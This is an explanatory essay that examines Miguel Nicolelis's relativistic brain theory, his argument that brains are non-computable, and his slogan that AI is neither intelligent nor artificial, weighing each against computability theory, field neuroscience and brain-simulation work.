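# Miguel Nicolelis on why brains are not computable and AI is not intelligent

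## Who is Miguel Nicolelis, and what is his theory of the brain?

Miguel Nicolelis, born in São Paulo in 1961, is a Brazilian physician and neuroscientist best known for his work on brain-machine interfaces, which record brain activity and turn it into commands for a device, or send signals back to the brain. He is also a persistent critic of the idea that the brain is a kind of digital computer. He holds that no digital computer can simulate a brain and that artificial intelligence is not intelligent. He bases both views on the relativistic brain theory, an account of how brains work that he developed with the mathematician Ronald Cicurel.

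Nicolelis trained in medicine and physiology at the University of São Paulo and joined Duke University in North Carolina in 1994. His last regular posts at Duke ended in 2021, and he has been Professor Emeritus of Neurobiology since then, according to the dated list of appointments in his Duke faculty profile, *Miguel Angelo L. Nicolelis*. Some reference works and an old biographical text on Duke's website still list him as a serving professor. He also founded a neuroscience institute in Natal, in north-eastern Brazil, and the Walk Again Project, which builds robotic exoskeletons for paralysed people. In 2014 a paraplegic man wearing one of them made the ceremonial first kick of the football World Cup.

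His scientific reputation rests largely on a recording method. In *What Is Thinking?*, a chapter of his 2011 book *Beyond Boundaries*, Nicolelis writes that in the mid-1980s very few neuroscientists saw any reason to stop studying neurons one at a time. He wanted to record large populations of neurons at once in awake, active animals, and he spent some 25 years refining the implanted electrodes that make this possible. Duke University credits him with being the first to propose and demonstrate that animals and people can control prosthetic devices directly with their brain activity. That is a little generous, since his own team's papers trace the proposal to 1980 and the first experiments, in which monkeys learned to raise or lower the firing rate of single neurons, to 1969.

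### The monkeys and the robot arm

A 2003 experiment by a group Nicolelis led best shows what he took from this work. *Learning to Control a Brain–Machine Interface for Reaching and Grasping by Primates*, by Carmena, Lebedev and colleagues, describes how two adult female rhesus monkeys learned to operate a robot arm with their brain activity. Surgeons implanted 96 hair-thin wires in one monkey's brain and 320 in the other's, spread over several areas at the front and top of the brain involved in movement and touch. The team recorded up to 90 single neurons at a time from the first monkey, plus 95 "multiunits", channels that mix the spikes of several neighbouring cells. From the second, they recorded up to 75 single neurons and 175 multiunits.

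Each monkey sat in front of a screen and held a pole. In one task, it moved a cursor onto a target. In another, it squeezed the pole with a set force, and the cursor grew as its grip tightened. A third task combined the two, and the monkey had to reach for a virtual object and then grasp it. The monkey got juice when it succeeded.

For the first half hour of a session the monkey worked the pole by hand while a computer learned how its neurons' firing went with its movements. The method, a Wiener filter, is simple. The computer counts each neuron's spikes in slices of a tenth of a second and predicts the hand's position, speed or grip from a weighted sum of the last ten slices:

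y(t) = b + Σ a(u) x(t − u) + ε(t)

Here x holds the firing rates, u is the delay, a(u) holds the weights, b is a constant and ε is the remaining error. With 100 channels and ten delays, the computer must fit a thousand weights for each quantity it predicts. The researchers then froze the weights, disconnected the pole and used the predictions to move the cursor, and later the robot arm.

While the monkeys still used the pole, the models accounted for up to 85% of the variation in hand position, 80% in hand velocity and 95% in gripping force. Under brain control, both monkeys performed far above chance. They eventually stopped moving their arms, and their muscles were nearly inactive while they kept hitting targets with the cursor. When the team added the robot, with its delay of 60 to 90 milliseconds, performance dropped and then recovered over about seven sessions.

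To test how many neurons this takes, Carmena and colleagues removed neurons from the data at random, one by one, and refitted the model each time. Predictions worsened steadily, and an acceptable one typically needed more than 30 neurons. Every area they sampled carried some information about every movement, though unequally. In the primary motor cortex, 33 to 56 cells accounted for 73% of the variation in hand position, while 64 or so in the posterior parietal cortex accounted for only 25%, though they predicted grip well. The team concluded that the brain spreads the planning of a movement over large populations in many areas, so an interface should record from many neurons. Rival groups were then using 8 to 30 cells, on simpler tasks. Because the team removed neurons at random, the test also doesn't show how well a small, carefully chosen set might do. Still, the data give good support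 to the broad point that populations matter more than any single cell.

A second result is more relevant to the later theory. As the monkeys learned, many neurons changed which directions of movement they responded to, and cells began to fire more synchronously. Carmena and colleagues proposed that the monkeys' brains were incorporating the robot's behaviour into their representation of the body, and predicted that paralysed users would come to feel that such a device was part of them.

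Nothing in the experiment required electromagnetic fields, though. The decoder used only spikes and ran on a digital computer. Predicting a hand's path falls far short of simulating a brain, so the experiment doesn't refute what Nicolelis later argued, but it doesn't support the case for fields either.

### Turing machines and the halting problem

That later argument relies on an idea from mathematics. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine with a tape of squares, as long as it needs to be, and a head that reads one square at a time. A finite table of rules specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next, or whether to stop, based on the symbol under the head and the machine's current state. The machine is very slow, but with enough tape and time it can carry out any program that runs on a laptop or in a data centre. Most mathematicians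 accept that it can carry out any step-by-step procedure, which is why a Turing machine marks the limit of what digital computers can do.

A function is computable if some Turing machine, given any input, eventually stops with the right answer. Turing proved that some well-defined functions are not computable. His best-known example, in its modern form, is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever.

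Suppose a program H could always determine correctly whether a given program would stop on a given input. One could then write a second program, D, that takes the text of any program and runs H to check whether that program would stop when given its own text. D then does the opposite of what H predicts, looping forever if H outputs "stops" and stopping if H outputs "runs forever". When D is given its own text, it therefore stops only if H predicted that it would run forever, and runs forever only if H predicted that it would stop. H is wrong in both cases, so no such program can exist.

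"Non-computable" is therefore a much stronger word than "difficult". A calculation that would take longer than the sun will last is still computable. The proof rules out a single method that works for every program to tell whether it will stop, but plenty of individual programs obviously do stop.

### From spikes to fields

Ronald Cicurel, born in Cairo in 1945, came to brain research from mathematical logic and the philosophy of science. Pacífico and Dantas (2023), reviewing his book with Nicolelis for a Brazilian medical journal, name him as a founder of the Blue Brain project, a Swiss attempt to build a synthetic brain by reverse engineering. If so, he later argued against the premise of a project he had helped start. Kios Press, a small publisher, released the book, *The Relativistic Brain*, in 2015. The Nicolelis Lab presents it as "the inaugural manifesto of a movement". The book proposes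 a theory of brain function and argues against computationalism, the view that the brain's mental work is computation of a kind that a digital computer could also perform.

A neuron either fires a spike or does not, and in that respect it resembles a digital switch. Nicolelis and Cicurel start from this ordinary neuroscience and treat firing as the digital-like half of the brain.

Their other half is analogue, meaning that it varies smoothly instead of jumping between fixed values. The electric currents in neurons produce electric and magnetic fields. *Miguel Nicolelis and Ronald Cicurel on the Human Mind* (2016), a blog post that goes through the book step by step, gives the reasoning that leads from these fields to the mind. If the mind emerges from brain activity, and is more than chemistry or firing, then it presumably works through one of the four forces of physics, and electromagnetism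 is the most likely. This argument is weak because chemistry and neural firing are electromagnetic too, so choosing that force does not favour fields over spikes. The case for fields rests instead on the assumption that the mind is more than chemistry or firing.

White matter consists of long nerve fibres, most of them in fatty insulation, that run in bundles between distant parts of the brain. Nicolelis and Cicurel think that volleys of spikes passing through these bundles create magnetic fields, much as current does when it passes through a coil of wire, and they call the bundles "biological coils". In their theory, the many small fields add up to a pattern that covers the whole brain.

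When neurons fire, they create the fields, and the fields in turn alter when the neurons fire and even how their networks are organised, which changes the fields again. On this theory, perception, pain, dreaming and the sense of self all arise from that continuous interaction. The theory also holds that the brain has no program that could be extracted and run on other hardware, because its information is part of the tissue. The two men infer from this that no Turing machine could reproduce the brain. In *Miguel Nicolelis*, an interview for The Mind of the Universe, Nicolelis said that the mind has analogue components and that digital processes "can approximate, but they cannot emulate" them.

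The last element is a model of the body and the world that the brain holds and constantly revises. The monkeys' brains had apparently incorporated a metal arm into such a model. This is probably the least controversial part of the theory and the part that depends least on fields, since the 2003 team inferred it from spikes.

Nicolelis uses "relativistic" to mean that what a brain knows is relative to that brain, its evolution and its history. The term has nothing to do with Einstein's equations. In *O Verdadeiro Criador de Tudo* (2024), the European Portuguese edition of his later book, he imagines Mr. Spock arriving from Vulcan with his own physics. Nicolelis thinks Spock's theories would differ completely from ours because a different kind of brain had made them, and that neither account would be more exact. One can accept much of this without accepting his claims about magnetic fields,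 and vice versa.

That later book is *The True Creator of Everything*, which Yale University Press published in English in 2020. The creator of the title is the human brain, and Nicolelis (2020) sets out to explain all of human culture by a few principles of brain function. He presents the theory in chapters 3 to 5. Chapter 3 describes it in terms of information, comparing the bits of the American engineer Claude Shannon, which measure how improbable a message is, with a richer kind of information that Nicolelis names after the logician Kurt Gödel. Chapter 4 is about "biological solenoids" (a solenoid is a coil that makes a magnetic field), and chapter 5 is titled "It All Comes Down to One Picotesla of Magnetic Power". A picotesla is a trillionth of a tesla, and the Earth's magnetic field is about fifty million times stronger.

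### Does the evidence support it?

Nicolelis and Cicurel meant the theory to be testable. Danaylov (2015), in *Miguel Nicolelis and Ronald Cicurel*, an interview recorded when the book was new, refers to 23 predictions that others could use to prove the theory false. The 2016 blog post reports two. The first is that the white-matter coils should stop functioning in deep sleep, in coma and under anaesthesia. The second is that brains should have needed more white matter as they evolved to be more complex, so comparing living animals should reveal a gradient.

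Neither would do much to distinguish this theory from its competitors. White matter makes up a larger share of larger mammalian brains, but a bigger brain needs longer fibres whether or not they also act as coils. The prediction about sleep would be a stronger test if someone made it precise. White-matter fibres still carry spikes during sleep, and the slow electrical waves of deep sleep are larger at the scalp than those of waking. "Stop functioning" must therefore mean a particular change in a particular field, and the prediction would have to specify the size of that change.

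The more interesting evidence comes from researchers who were not testing Nicolelis's theory. Most neuroscientists long regarded the brain's fields as a by-product, but that view has weakened. In Scientific American's *Consciousness Might Hide in Our Brain's Electric Fields*, Tamlyn Hunt, a philosopher who favours field theories, describes a 2019 experiment from Dominique Durand's laboratory at Case Western Reserve University. The team cut a slice of mouse hippocampus, a region involved in memory, completely in two. Activity still crossed the cut, with almost no change in the measured voltage. No synapses, the junctions through which neurons normally signal, connected the halves, so the electric field must have carried the influence. The reviewers found this so odd that they made the team repeat the experiment twice. The effect mostly vanished once the gap reached 400 microns, less than half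 a millimetre.

Hunt also argues that fields travel through grey matter about 5,000 times faster than spikes, and that cubing this figure gives a potential information density 125 billion times higher. He admits that the brain may use little of this potential. Even the potential is doubtful, since a signal's speed does not determine how much information it carries.

The most developed recent work comes from Earl Miller's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to MIT's Picower Institute, Miller, Scott Brincat and Jefferson Roy propose that slow brain waves act like moving stencils, determining where and when faster waves can process sensory information. The waves arise from spikes and then help to coordinate further spikes through the electric field. Where waves cross, they add and subtract, which would amount to analogue computation. Closer To Truth's *Miller’s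 Brain Waves Analog Organization of Cortex* cites statements of this view from 2025 and 2026. The idea is clearly no longer fringe, since a special lecture at the Neuroscience 2025 meeting in San Diego, presented in Neuronline's *Cognition Emerges from Neural Dynamics*, made the same case for electric fields and "energy-efficient analog computing".

These findings support one part of the relativistic brain theory, the loop between spikes and fields, but they do less to support the rest. Miller says that direct evidence of the analogue computations is still to come, and in his account synapses still store the memories and goals, while the waves select among them. The fields in these studies are also electric fields in grey matter, which in Durand's case acted over less than half a millimetre. The studies don't test Nicolelis's distinctive claim that magnetic fields from white matter bind the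 entire brain together.

Whether fields produce the mind is a separate question. Miller's best evidence is that three anaesthetic drugs, which act on different molecules, all disrupt the brain's large-scale waves and cause unconsciousness. This links consciousness to the organisation of the waves. But the waves come from spikes, and the pattern of spiking breaks up when the waves do, so either fields or coordinated firing could produce the mind. An experiment to distinguish these explanations would have to change the field without changing the firing, or the reverse. Evidence that each drives the other suggests this would be hard to do.

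### McFadden's opposite lesson

Johnjoe McFadden, a geneticist at the University of Surrey, reached a similar theory more than a decade earlier. *Synchronous Firing and Its Influence on the Brain’s Electromagnetic Field*, his 2002 paper, estimated the strength of the brain's field and its likely effect on neurons. He has since been franker than Nicolelis about the theory's hard step. McFadden writes that the brain is well known to generate a field, but that it is "far harder to prove" that this field is the seat of consciousness.

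In Nicolelis's theory, the brain is also a hybrid. The network of neurons works like a digital computer and processes many things at once, unconsciously. The field combines the neurons' activity through wave interference and passes the results back to them through ion channels, pores in the neuron's membrane that open and close with voltage. Because the brain has only one such field, we can hold only one thought at a time.

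Nicolelis could agree with nearly all of this so far. But McFadden (2025), in *Computing with Electromagnetic Fields Rather Than Binary Digits*, draws a conclusion that Nicolelis rejects. McFadden argues that if consciousness depends on fields, engineers should build computers that use them, and that such hybrids might be generally intelligent and perhaps conscious. The paper proposes a kind of machine that nobody has yet shown to think. It also attributes both general intelligence and consciousness to the field, and the claim about general intelligence looks weaker now that ordinary digital systems handle such a wide range of intellectual work.

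McFadden's reading of what a field theory implies is more natural, though, because electromagnetic fields are not unique to living things. If the problem with digital computers is that they lack the right kind of field, the solution is to build a different kind of computer. To rule out thinking machines of every sort, Nicolelis needs a further premise about living tissue itself, which a theory of fields can't provide.

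## Does it follow that no computer can simulate a brain?

Even if the brain depends on its electromagnetic fields, Nicolelis needs a further argument to show that a digital computer can't simulate it, that is, calculate its behavior to a stated accuracy. He has offered several arguments, but he tends not to separate three different conclusions. The first is that simulating a brain is impractical, because brains are so complicated and neuroscientists still know so little about them. The second is that it is impossible in principle, whatever the computer's speed, memory and data. The third is that even a perfect simulation wouldn't be a mind, just as a simulated storm doesn't make the computer wet.

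The word "non-computable" is needed only for the claim that simulating a brain is impossible in principle. In an interview excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *The brain is not computable* (2013), Nicolelis said that "the brain is not computable and no engineering can reproduce it", which moves from what a Turing machine can calculate to what any engineer could ever build. His book with Ronald Cicurel commits him to impossibility in principle. *Miguel Nicolelis and Ronald Cicurel on the Human Mind* reports that they call the brain a "hypercomputer", a device more powerful than any Turing machine.

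Most of Nicolelis's arguments are decent evidence that simulating a brain is hard, and some are relevant to whether a simulation would have a mind. But they do little to show that simulation is impossible in principle.

### Evolution and the missing blueprint

"The brain is not a mechanism; it's an organism," Nicolelis told Kathleen Miles of The WorldPost in 2015. He argued that evolution is a long series of accidents, that we wouldn't be here if it happened again, and that the brain can't be reverse engineered because nobody drew up a blueprint for it.

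The premise is plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because copying an existing brain doesn't require replaying its history. Surveyors can map a river even though its course results from unrepeatable accidents. People use reverse engineering when they have no blueprint, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers apply it to brains. They preserve the brain chemically, slice it into sections tens of nanometres thick, photograph these with an electron microscope and use software to trace each neuron from slice to slice. They have mapped several entire fruit fly brains this way. The cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish.

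Nicolelis could answer that a wiring diagram is not a brain. He told The Mind of the Universe that the brain's constant adaptation rules out "a digital machine that needs code to run". But a program can change its own stored values as it runs, and modellers already write rules that strengthen or weaken simulated synapses based on their activity. Even if the brain has no program to extract, as his theory holds, one can still copy its physical structure.

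The harder problem is deciding how much of that structure to copy. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest that hormones, non-neuronal cells, the diffusion of signalling molecules and perhaps even the shapes of individual molecules might matter. If a faithful copy needs all of them, simulating a human brain could remain impractical for a very long time.

In the same interview, Nicolelis argued that technology can never be more complex than the mind that created it. His own account of evolution, in which a mindless process produced the brain, is a counterexample to the general idea that complex things need a more complex source. And a simulated brain would only have to match the original's complexity.

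### Can a digital machine follow a continuous field?

His argument that digital processes can only approximate analogue ones is more serious. A digital computer stores numbers with finitely many digits, while the strength of a field can vary smoothly.

That is true, but engineers routinely simulate continuous things, such as airflow over a wing and the weather. They divide space and time into small steps and make the steps smaller when they need more accuracy. In *Comentários a uma entrevista de Miguel Nicolelis* (2023), a commentary on a newspaper interview, the computer scientist Valdemar Setzer points out that analogue computers, which solved equations with continuous voltages, disappeared because digital machines could simulate them far more precisely. Setzer does not support computationalism, since he doubts that the brain produces thought at all.

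The brain's electric fields are no exception. In the simplest standard model, the voltage that neurons produce at a point r in the surrounding tissue is

φ(r) = (1/4πκ) Σ Iₙ / |r − rₙ|

where Iₙ is the current that crosses the cell membrane at position rₙ and κ is the tissue's conductivity. A computer adds up the currents, each divided by its distance from r, and can then feed the result back into the simulated neurons. Dominique Durand's team, which sent activity across a cut in a slice of mouse brain, also built a computer model of such tissue. In both the model and real slices, applied fields of natural strength could alter or block the spread of activity. So researchers have already simulated a small version of the loop between spikes and fields on a digital machine.

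The Church-Turing thesis is the principle that a Turing machine can carry out any step-by-step procedure. Nicolelis told Miles that its originators never meant it to apply to the natural world. This is a fair point, since their subject was procedures that a person could follow with pencil and paper. But if the thesis doesn't cover brains, it leaves open whether brains are computable. Nicolelis also mistakenly described non-computable functions as "things that cannot be solved analytically". No general formula of the usual kind gives the motion of three bodies under gravity, yet computers calculate such orbits every day.

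Could a continuous process be non-computable in the strict sense? On paper, yes. In 1981 the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards studied the wave equation,

∂²u/∂t² = ∇²u

which, with suitable units, also governs electromagnetic waves in empty space. They constructed a starting wave whose height a Turing machine can calculate at every point, to any accuracy. One unit of time later, no Turing machine can calculate the wave. This is possible because the later wave depends on the slope of the starting wave as well as its height, and a function can be computable even though its slope isn't.

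This theorem is about a real equation of physics, and it is the best precedent for Nicolelis's argument. But it requires a starting wave with structure at endlessly fine scales, and in 2002 Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong showed that a computer can calculate how the wave evolves if it receives the starting wave's slope as well as its height. Nobody has found anything like that starting wave in the brain, whose fields come from currents spread through wet tissue.

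Hava Siegelmann's work in the 1990s, some of it with Eduardo Sontag, is closer to neuroscience. They studied networks in which each artificial neuron updates its activity by the rule

xᵢ(t+1) = σ( Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + Σⱼ bᵢⱼ uⱼ(t) + cᵢ )

Here the x's are the neurons' activities, the u's are inputs, and a, b and c are fixed weights. The function σ keeps the result between 0 and 1. These networks can compute exactly what Turing machines can if the weights are fractions, but more if the weights can be any real number. A real number has infinitely many digits, so a single weight could encode the answer to the halting problem for every program, and the network could read the digits off one by one. All the extra power comes from the infinite precision of a weight that someone has to set in advance.

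Noise removes that power. In 1998 Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved that any amount of the usual kinds of analogue noise reduces such networks to finite automata, which have a fixed, finite memory and are weaker than Turing machines. Noise blurs together states that lie very close to each other, so the network can reliably tell only finitely many apart. Real neurons are noisy. Setzer notes that a neuron given the same input sometimes fires and sometimes doesn't.

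Nicolelis could object that the proof covers systems that update in steps and must give reliable yes-or-no answers, and that a living brain is not like that. He could also suggest that apparent noise is signal. Either might be true, but he would then have to identify a brain process that keeps its extra precision at body temperature. Randomness alone won't help, because Claude Shannon and three colleagues showed in 1956 that adding fair coin tosses to a Turing machine doesn't enlarge the set of functions it can reliably compute.

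### Chaos and prediction

Nicolelis often argues that the brain is non-computable because it is unpredictable. In the interview with Miles, he compared the brain to the weather and the stock market, and said that no algorithm will ever predict, second by second, what he will search for on Google.

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If they grow at a rate λ, a forecast stays within a given tolerance for a time

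t = (1/λ) ln(tolerance / initial error)

Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 1 per second and that the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches 1. With an initial error of 10⁻¹⁵, this happens after about 35 seconds. Measuring the starting state a quadrillion times more accurately, to within 10⁻³⁰, extends the forecast to only about 69 seconds. Each further digit adds 2.3 seconds, so an hour's forecast would need more than 1,500 correct digits. No instrument can measure anything to even thirty digits.

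If brains behave like this, nobody will ever predict for long what a particular person will think, because nobody can measure a brain's state exactly. But given exact starting values and computable equations, a Turing machine can calculate a chaotic system as far ahead as anyone likes. The measurement limit also doesn't prevent a computer from running something that behaves like a brain. Climate models can't forecast whether it will rain in São Paulo on a given day next year, but they produce realistic storms. Similarly, a perfect biological copy of someone's brain would still be a brain, even though it would soon diverge from the original.

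### Gödelian information

Nicolelis and Cicurel's most distinctive argument concerns meaning. Under Shannon's measure, a message with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so a message with one chance in eight carries three bits whether it announces a birth or a lottery result. They contrast Shannon information with Gödelian information, which carries meaning and exists only as part of living tissue. In their view, brains handle both kinds, but Turing machines can handle only Shannon information.

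Shannon did leave meaning out of his measure of information, because a telephone engineer has to transmit every message regardless of what it means. That doesn't imply that a machine whose memory we count in bits can't process meaning. To call something non-computable, one has to specify a function, with definite inputs and outputs, and prove that no Turing machine can calculate it. Turing did this for the halting problem. "Meaning embodied in tissue" is not such a function. Neither are intelligence, intuition, creativity and the sense of beauty, which Nicolelis called non-computable in a 2023 interview with the newspaper Folha de São Paulo that Setzer reprints. Nicolelis asked there what the formula for beauty was, but the lack of a known formula doesn't prove that beauty is non-computable.

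He could reply that symbols mean something only to a living creature with a body and a history, a view many philosophers would take seriously. That is a reason to doubt that a simulated brain would understand anything, but not a reason to expect it to behave differently from the original.

The name "Gödelian" recalls an older, more precise argument. In 1931 Kurt Gödel considered formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules that a computer could check. For any such system F strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, he showed how to write a statement G that amounts to "F cannot prove G". If F is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, then F can't prove G, so G is true.

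The philosopher John Lucas, in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose, from 1989, concluded from this that the mind is not a machine. They argued that if F captured everything a human mathematician could ever prove, the mathematician could still see that G is true. F can't prove G, so F would not have captured everything after all. Nicolelis relied on a looser version of this argument when he told Miles that Gödel had shown mathematicians need intuition, which a computer will never produce.

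The argument is weak because the mathematician can see that G is true only by knowing that F is consistent. F can prove "if F is consistent, then G", so the mathematician's only advantage is knowing that F is consistent, which F can't prove. Nobody knows this about a system complicated enough to reproduce everything a mathematician would assert. Able logicians have been wrong about much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic before Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it in 1902. And if human reasoning is inconsistent, Gödel's theorem places no limit on a machine that copies it.

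Penrose answers that such errors are slips that mathematicians can correct, and that their underlying standards are sound. The standards may be sound, but nobody has proved it, and machines can correct slips too. Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion in 1951. He argued that either the mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems about whole numbers that no human mind can ever solve, but his theorem doesn't determine which.

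### Was Turing's oracle a human being?

Nicolelis also cites Turing in support of his view. In the Folha interview, he said that Turing knew his machine couldn't solve certain problems, and that when it gets stuck, one has to call on an oracle to decide. "The oracle is a human being," he added. Setzer, who has studied Turing's life closely, replied that he didn't know of any such remark.

Turing's 1939 paper, *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, doesn't support the claim that no computer can simulate a brain. Turing imagined "some unspecified means of solving number-theoretic problems", which he called a kind of oracle. He said nothing about its nature except that it "cannot be a machine", and he didn't identify it with a person. He used the oracle as a technical device to prove that some problems would remain unsolvable even for a machine that could consult one.

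Nicolelis may have in mind another part of the paper, where Turing describes mathematical reasoning as a combination of intuition and ingenuity, and looks for a way to show exactly where a proof relies on intuition. So Turing gave human judgement a role that no single formal system could fill. By 1950, though, he was defending the possibility of thinking machines. He answered the objection from Gödel's theorem by noting that nobody had proved the human intellect free of similar limitations.

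Humans would make poor oracles anyway. An oracle would have to determine correctly, for every program, whether it stops. One short program searches for an even number greater than two that is not the sum of two primes. It stops only if the conjecture that Christian Goldbach made in 1742 is false, and more than 250 years later mathematicians still could not tell whether the program would stop.

### Do his own machines count against him?

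Nicolelis became known for algorithms that turn brain activity into movement, and he told The Mind of the Universe that the same mathematical approach worked in rats, monkeys and people. This seems to conflict with his belief that the brain is not computable. In Nautilus' *Yes, Your Brain Does Process Information* (2016), David Krakauer, a complexity theorist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues that brain-controlled robotic limbs and cochlear implants show how well Shannon's information theory applies to the brain.

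Nicolelis answers that movement is a special case. He told Folha that when his team linked several brains together, the brains exchanged motor commands, which can be reduced to digital logic. They didn't exchange feelings, he said, and nobody will ever read another person's mind. He also told Brasil de Fato, a Brazilian news outlet, that nobody can extract memories and emotions from a brain like data from a computer.

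This is partly right, since decoding a movement, as in the monkey experiment, falls far short of simulating a brain. Setzer calls the work purely empirical because it doesn't explain how the brain generated the signals.

The division between commands and feelings creates problems for Nicolelis. In the relativistic brain theory, movement comes from the same interaction of spikes and fields as everything else the brain does. If that interaction is non-computable, he has to explain why algorithms can approximate its motor output so easily. But if some of the brain's work is digital enough for an algorithm, he needs a test that separates it from the rest, other than the fact that engineers haven't decoded the rest yet. The privacy of a feeling also doesn't make the brain activity behind it non-computable.

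### Simulated flies and mice

Philip Shiu and colleagues built a digital model of the fruit fly's brain from its wiring diagram and from predictions of which chemical signal each neuron uses. According to Human Progress' *The first multi behavior brain upload*, a reposted announcement, this model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. The model had no body, so the figure can't refer to how well it walked or groomed.

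In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, connected a fly brain model to a virtual body in a physics simulator and obtained several behaviours. The model has more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Carboncopies, in a call for clear definitions and tests of success, reports that the company's chief executive seemingly confirmed on social media that it had uploaded a fly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) was more modest, describing the fly as a work in progress that combined other groups' models. Some neuroscientists nonetheless accused the company of gross misrepresentation, according to *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*.

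Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, soon showed why lifelike movement is weak evidence. Her team attached the wiring of a nematode worm to a virtual fly's body and trained the combination until the worm's network could drive the fly. The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models* describes the result. Zanichelli and colleagues avoid judging a model by its behaviour alone by reserving the word "emulation" for models that produce the right behaviour through the same internal causes as the original, at a chosen level of detail.

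The largest of the detailed simulations is of the entire mouse cortex. University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) describes the model, which an American and Japanese team ran on the Fugaku supercomputer. It has 86 regions, 26 billion synapses and almost ten million neurons, and a human brain has about 8,600 times as many neurons. The team represented each neuron as a branching tree of compartments and calculated the flow of ions and the voltage in each compartment. One second of activity took about 32 seconds to compute, according to *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025). The team used real data on cell types and connections, but simulated the cortex at rest, as the Allen Institute notes, so there was no behaviour to compare with a living mouse's. Tadashi Yamazaki, who led the Japanese side, called the simulation "only the first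 step".

The main obstacle is now missing data, not the brain's size. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu and one of the mouse project's leaders, report that simplified models have already approached the scale of the human brain. But no method has yet recorded every spike from even 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, so nobody can fully check a model against the original. Most models also leave out neuromodulation, in which chemicals such as dopamine change how entire circuits respond. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it a strictly empirical question which details a faithful model needs, and the electric fields Nicolelis emphasises are one more candidate to test.

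## Why does he say AI is neither intelligent nor artificial?

Nicolelis most fully explained his best-known line about AI, that it is "neither intelligent nor artificial", in the July 2023 Folha interview that Setzer reprints. He was responding to the journalist, Pedro Teixeira, who had mentioned the large numbers of people who label data for AI systems. Nicolelis considers AI natural because humans create it. He said it isn't intelligent because intelligence is a product of natural selection and emerges from organisms as they interact with their surroundings and each other. Algorithms can walk and do things, he said, but "by definition" they are not intelligent.

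In a later talk in southern Brazil, which Brasil de Fato reported, he added to the definition that organisms interact in this way to maximise their survival. He said no machine does that or ever will, "at least the digital machines that we know". He described AI as a collection of powerful statistical methods, some of which he has used for 30 years.

Nicolelis told Folha that he had used the phrase for years and that the linguist Noam Chomsky was now using it too. He gave no dates, so we have only his word that he used it first. Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, used nearly the same words in her 2021 book *Atlas of AI*, but for different reasons. She argued that AI depends on minerals, fuel and human labour, and that its systems can't discern anything without extensive training. Her argument doesn't involve evolution. It also addresses Teixeira's question about data labellers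 better than Nicolelis's answer did.

By 2026 the slogan had become a nickname, NiNa, from the Portuguese *nem inteligente, nem artificial*. By April, the columnist Anderson Rohe was attributing it to Nicolelis. According to Terra's *Nem inteligente, nem artificial* (2026), Nicolelis used it again on 1 September at a conference in São Paulo, where he repeated that the brain is not a computer.

Setzer replies that whatever people make is artificial by any dictionary's definition. He points out that a tractor would be natural in Nicolelis's usage. Setzer is right, but his objection matters little because the important half of the slogan is the claim that AI is not intelligent.

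### Chess, parrots and the past

Nicolelis told Folha that a computer that beats the world chess champion is merely more efficient, because chess has predetermined rules. He said the same computer couldn't survive a match night at the stadium of Palmeiras, a São Paulo football club, because it can't generalise its intelligence and so wouldn't understand why a fight had started. He also doesn't count speed as intelligence, and described the tortoise as extremely intelligent, just slow.

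This criticism was fair to chess computers. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. It is less fair to language models, which can read an account of a brawl between fans and explain it sensibly, although they would still need a body to get out of the stadium safely.

Teixeira also asked whether language models were "statistical parrots", and Nicolelis agreed completely. The image comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who argued that such models string words together by probability, without reference to meaning. Language models do begin in roughly this way. Developers train them on an enormous amount of text to estimate

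P(next word | all the words so far)

and a model writes by picking a likely word, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Nicolelis called ChatGPT "a great plagiarist", because it mixes the work of thousands of people and presents the result as new. He made a related point in Terra's *Miguel Nicolelis reflete sobre impacto real da IA* (2026), where he said that AI builds "a future without a future" because it is based on what has already happened.

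The way developers train a model doesn't determine what it can do, though. A model that predicts the next line of a proof well has probably learned something about what makes proofs valid. Developers now also reward models for answers that turn out to be correct, whether or not anyone has written them before. Chess programs no longer need human examples either. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone, by playing against itself, and beat Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs.

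Nicolelis's complaint that AI is statistical is also odd, because in the talk that Brasil de Fato reported, he said that the brain keeps adapting its internal model to "the statistics of the world". If a brain can learn from past experience and still think of something new, he needs some further reason why a machine can't.

### A definition and a prediction

If intelligence is limited to evolved organisms, nothing a machine does could count against Nicolelis's claim that AI is not intelligent. A computer could run a company or discover a drug and still not qualify. We therefore can't use the definition to predict what machines will do.

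Nicolelis is free to use the word this way, but he also told Terra that scientists have no consensus on what intelligence is, so his definition can't settle whether AI is intelligent. It also fits ordinary usage badly. A bacterium that swims towards sugar seems to meet it, while a mathematician absorbed in a proof isn't obviously doing anything to survive. Nicolelis could answer that the mathematician's abilities evolved because they helped our ancestors survive. But then intelligence is the set of abilities, and something that didn't evolve might have them too. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition, roughly the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, allows for that possibility. The Palmeiras example relies on a similar definition.

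Setzer takes a position in between. He thinks plants, animals and machines all have "embodied" intelligence, and that programs have it because a programmer's thinking went into them. He thinks only humans have "creative" intelligence, which brings new ideas into the world. Nicolelis can't easily borrow this distinction, because Setzer doubts that the brain produces thought. Setzer's examples of wholly new ideas are the zip fastener and the computer. The computer is a doubtful example, since Turing modelled his machine on a person calculating with pencil and paper.

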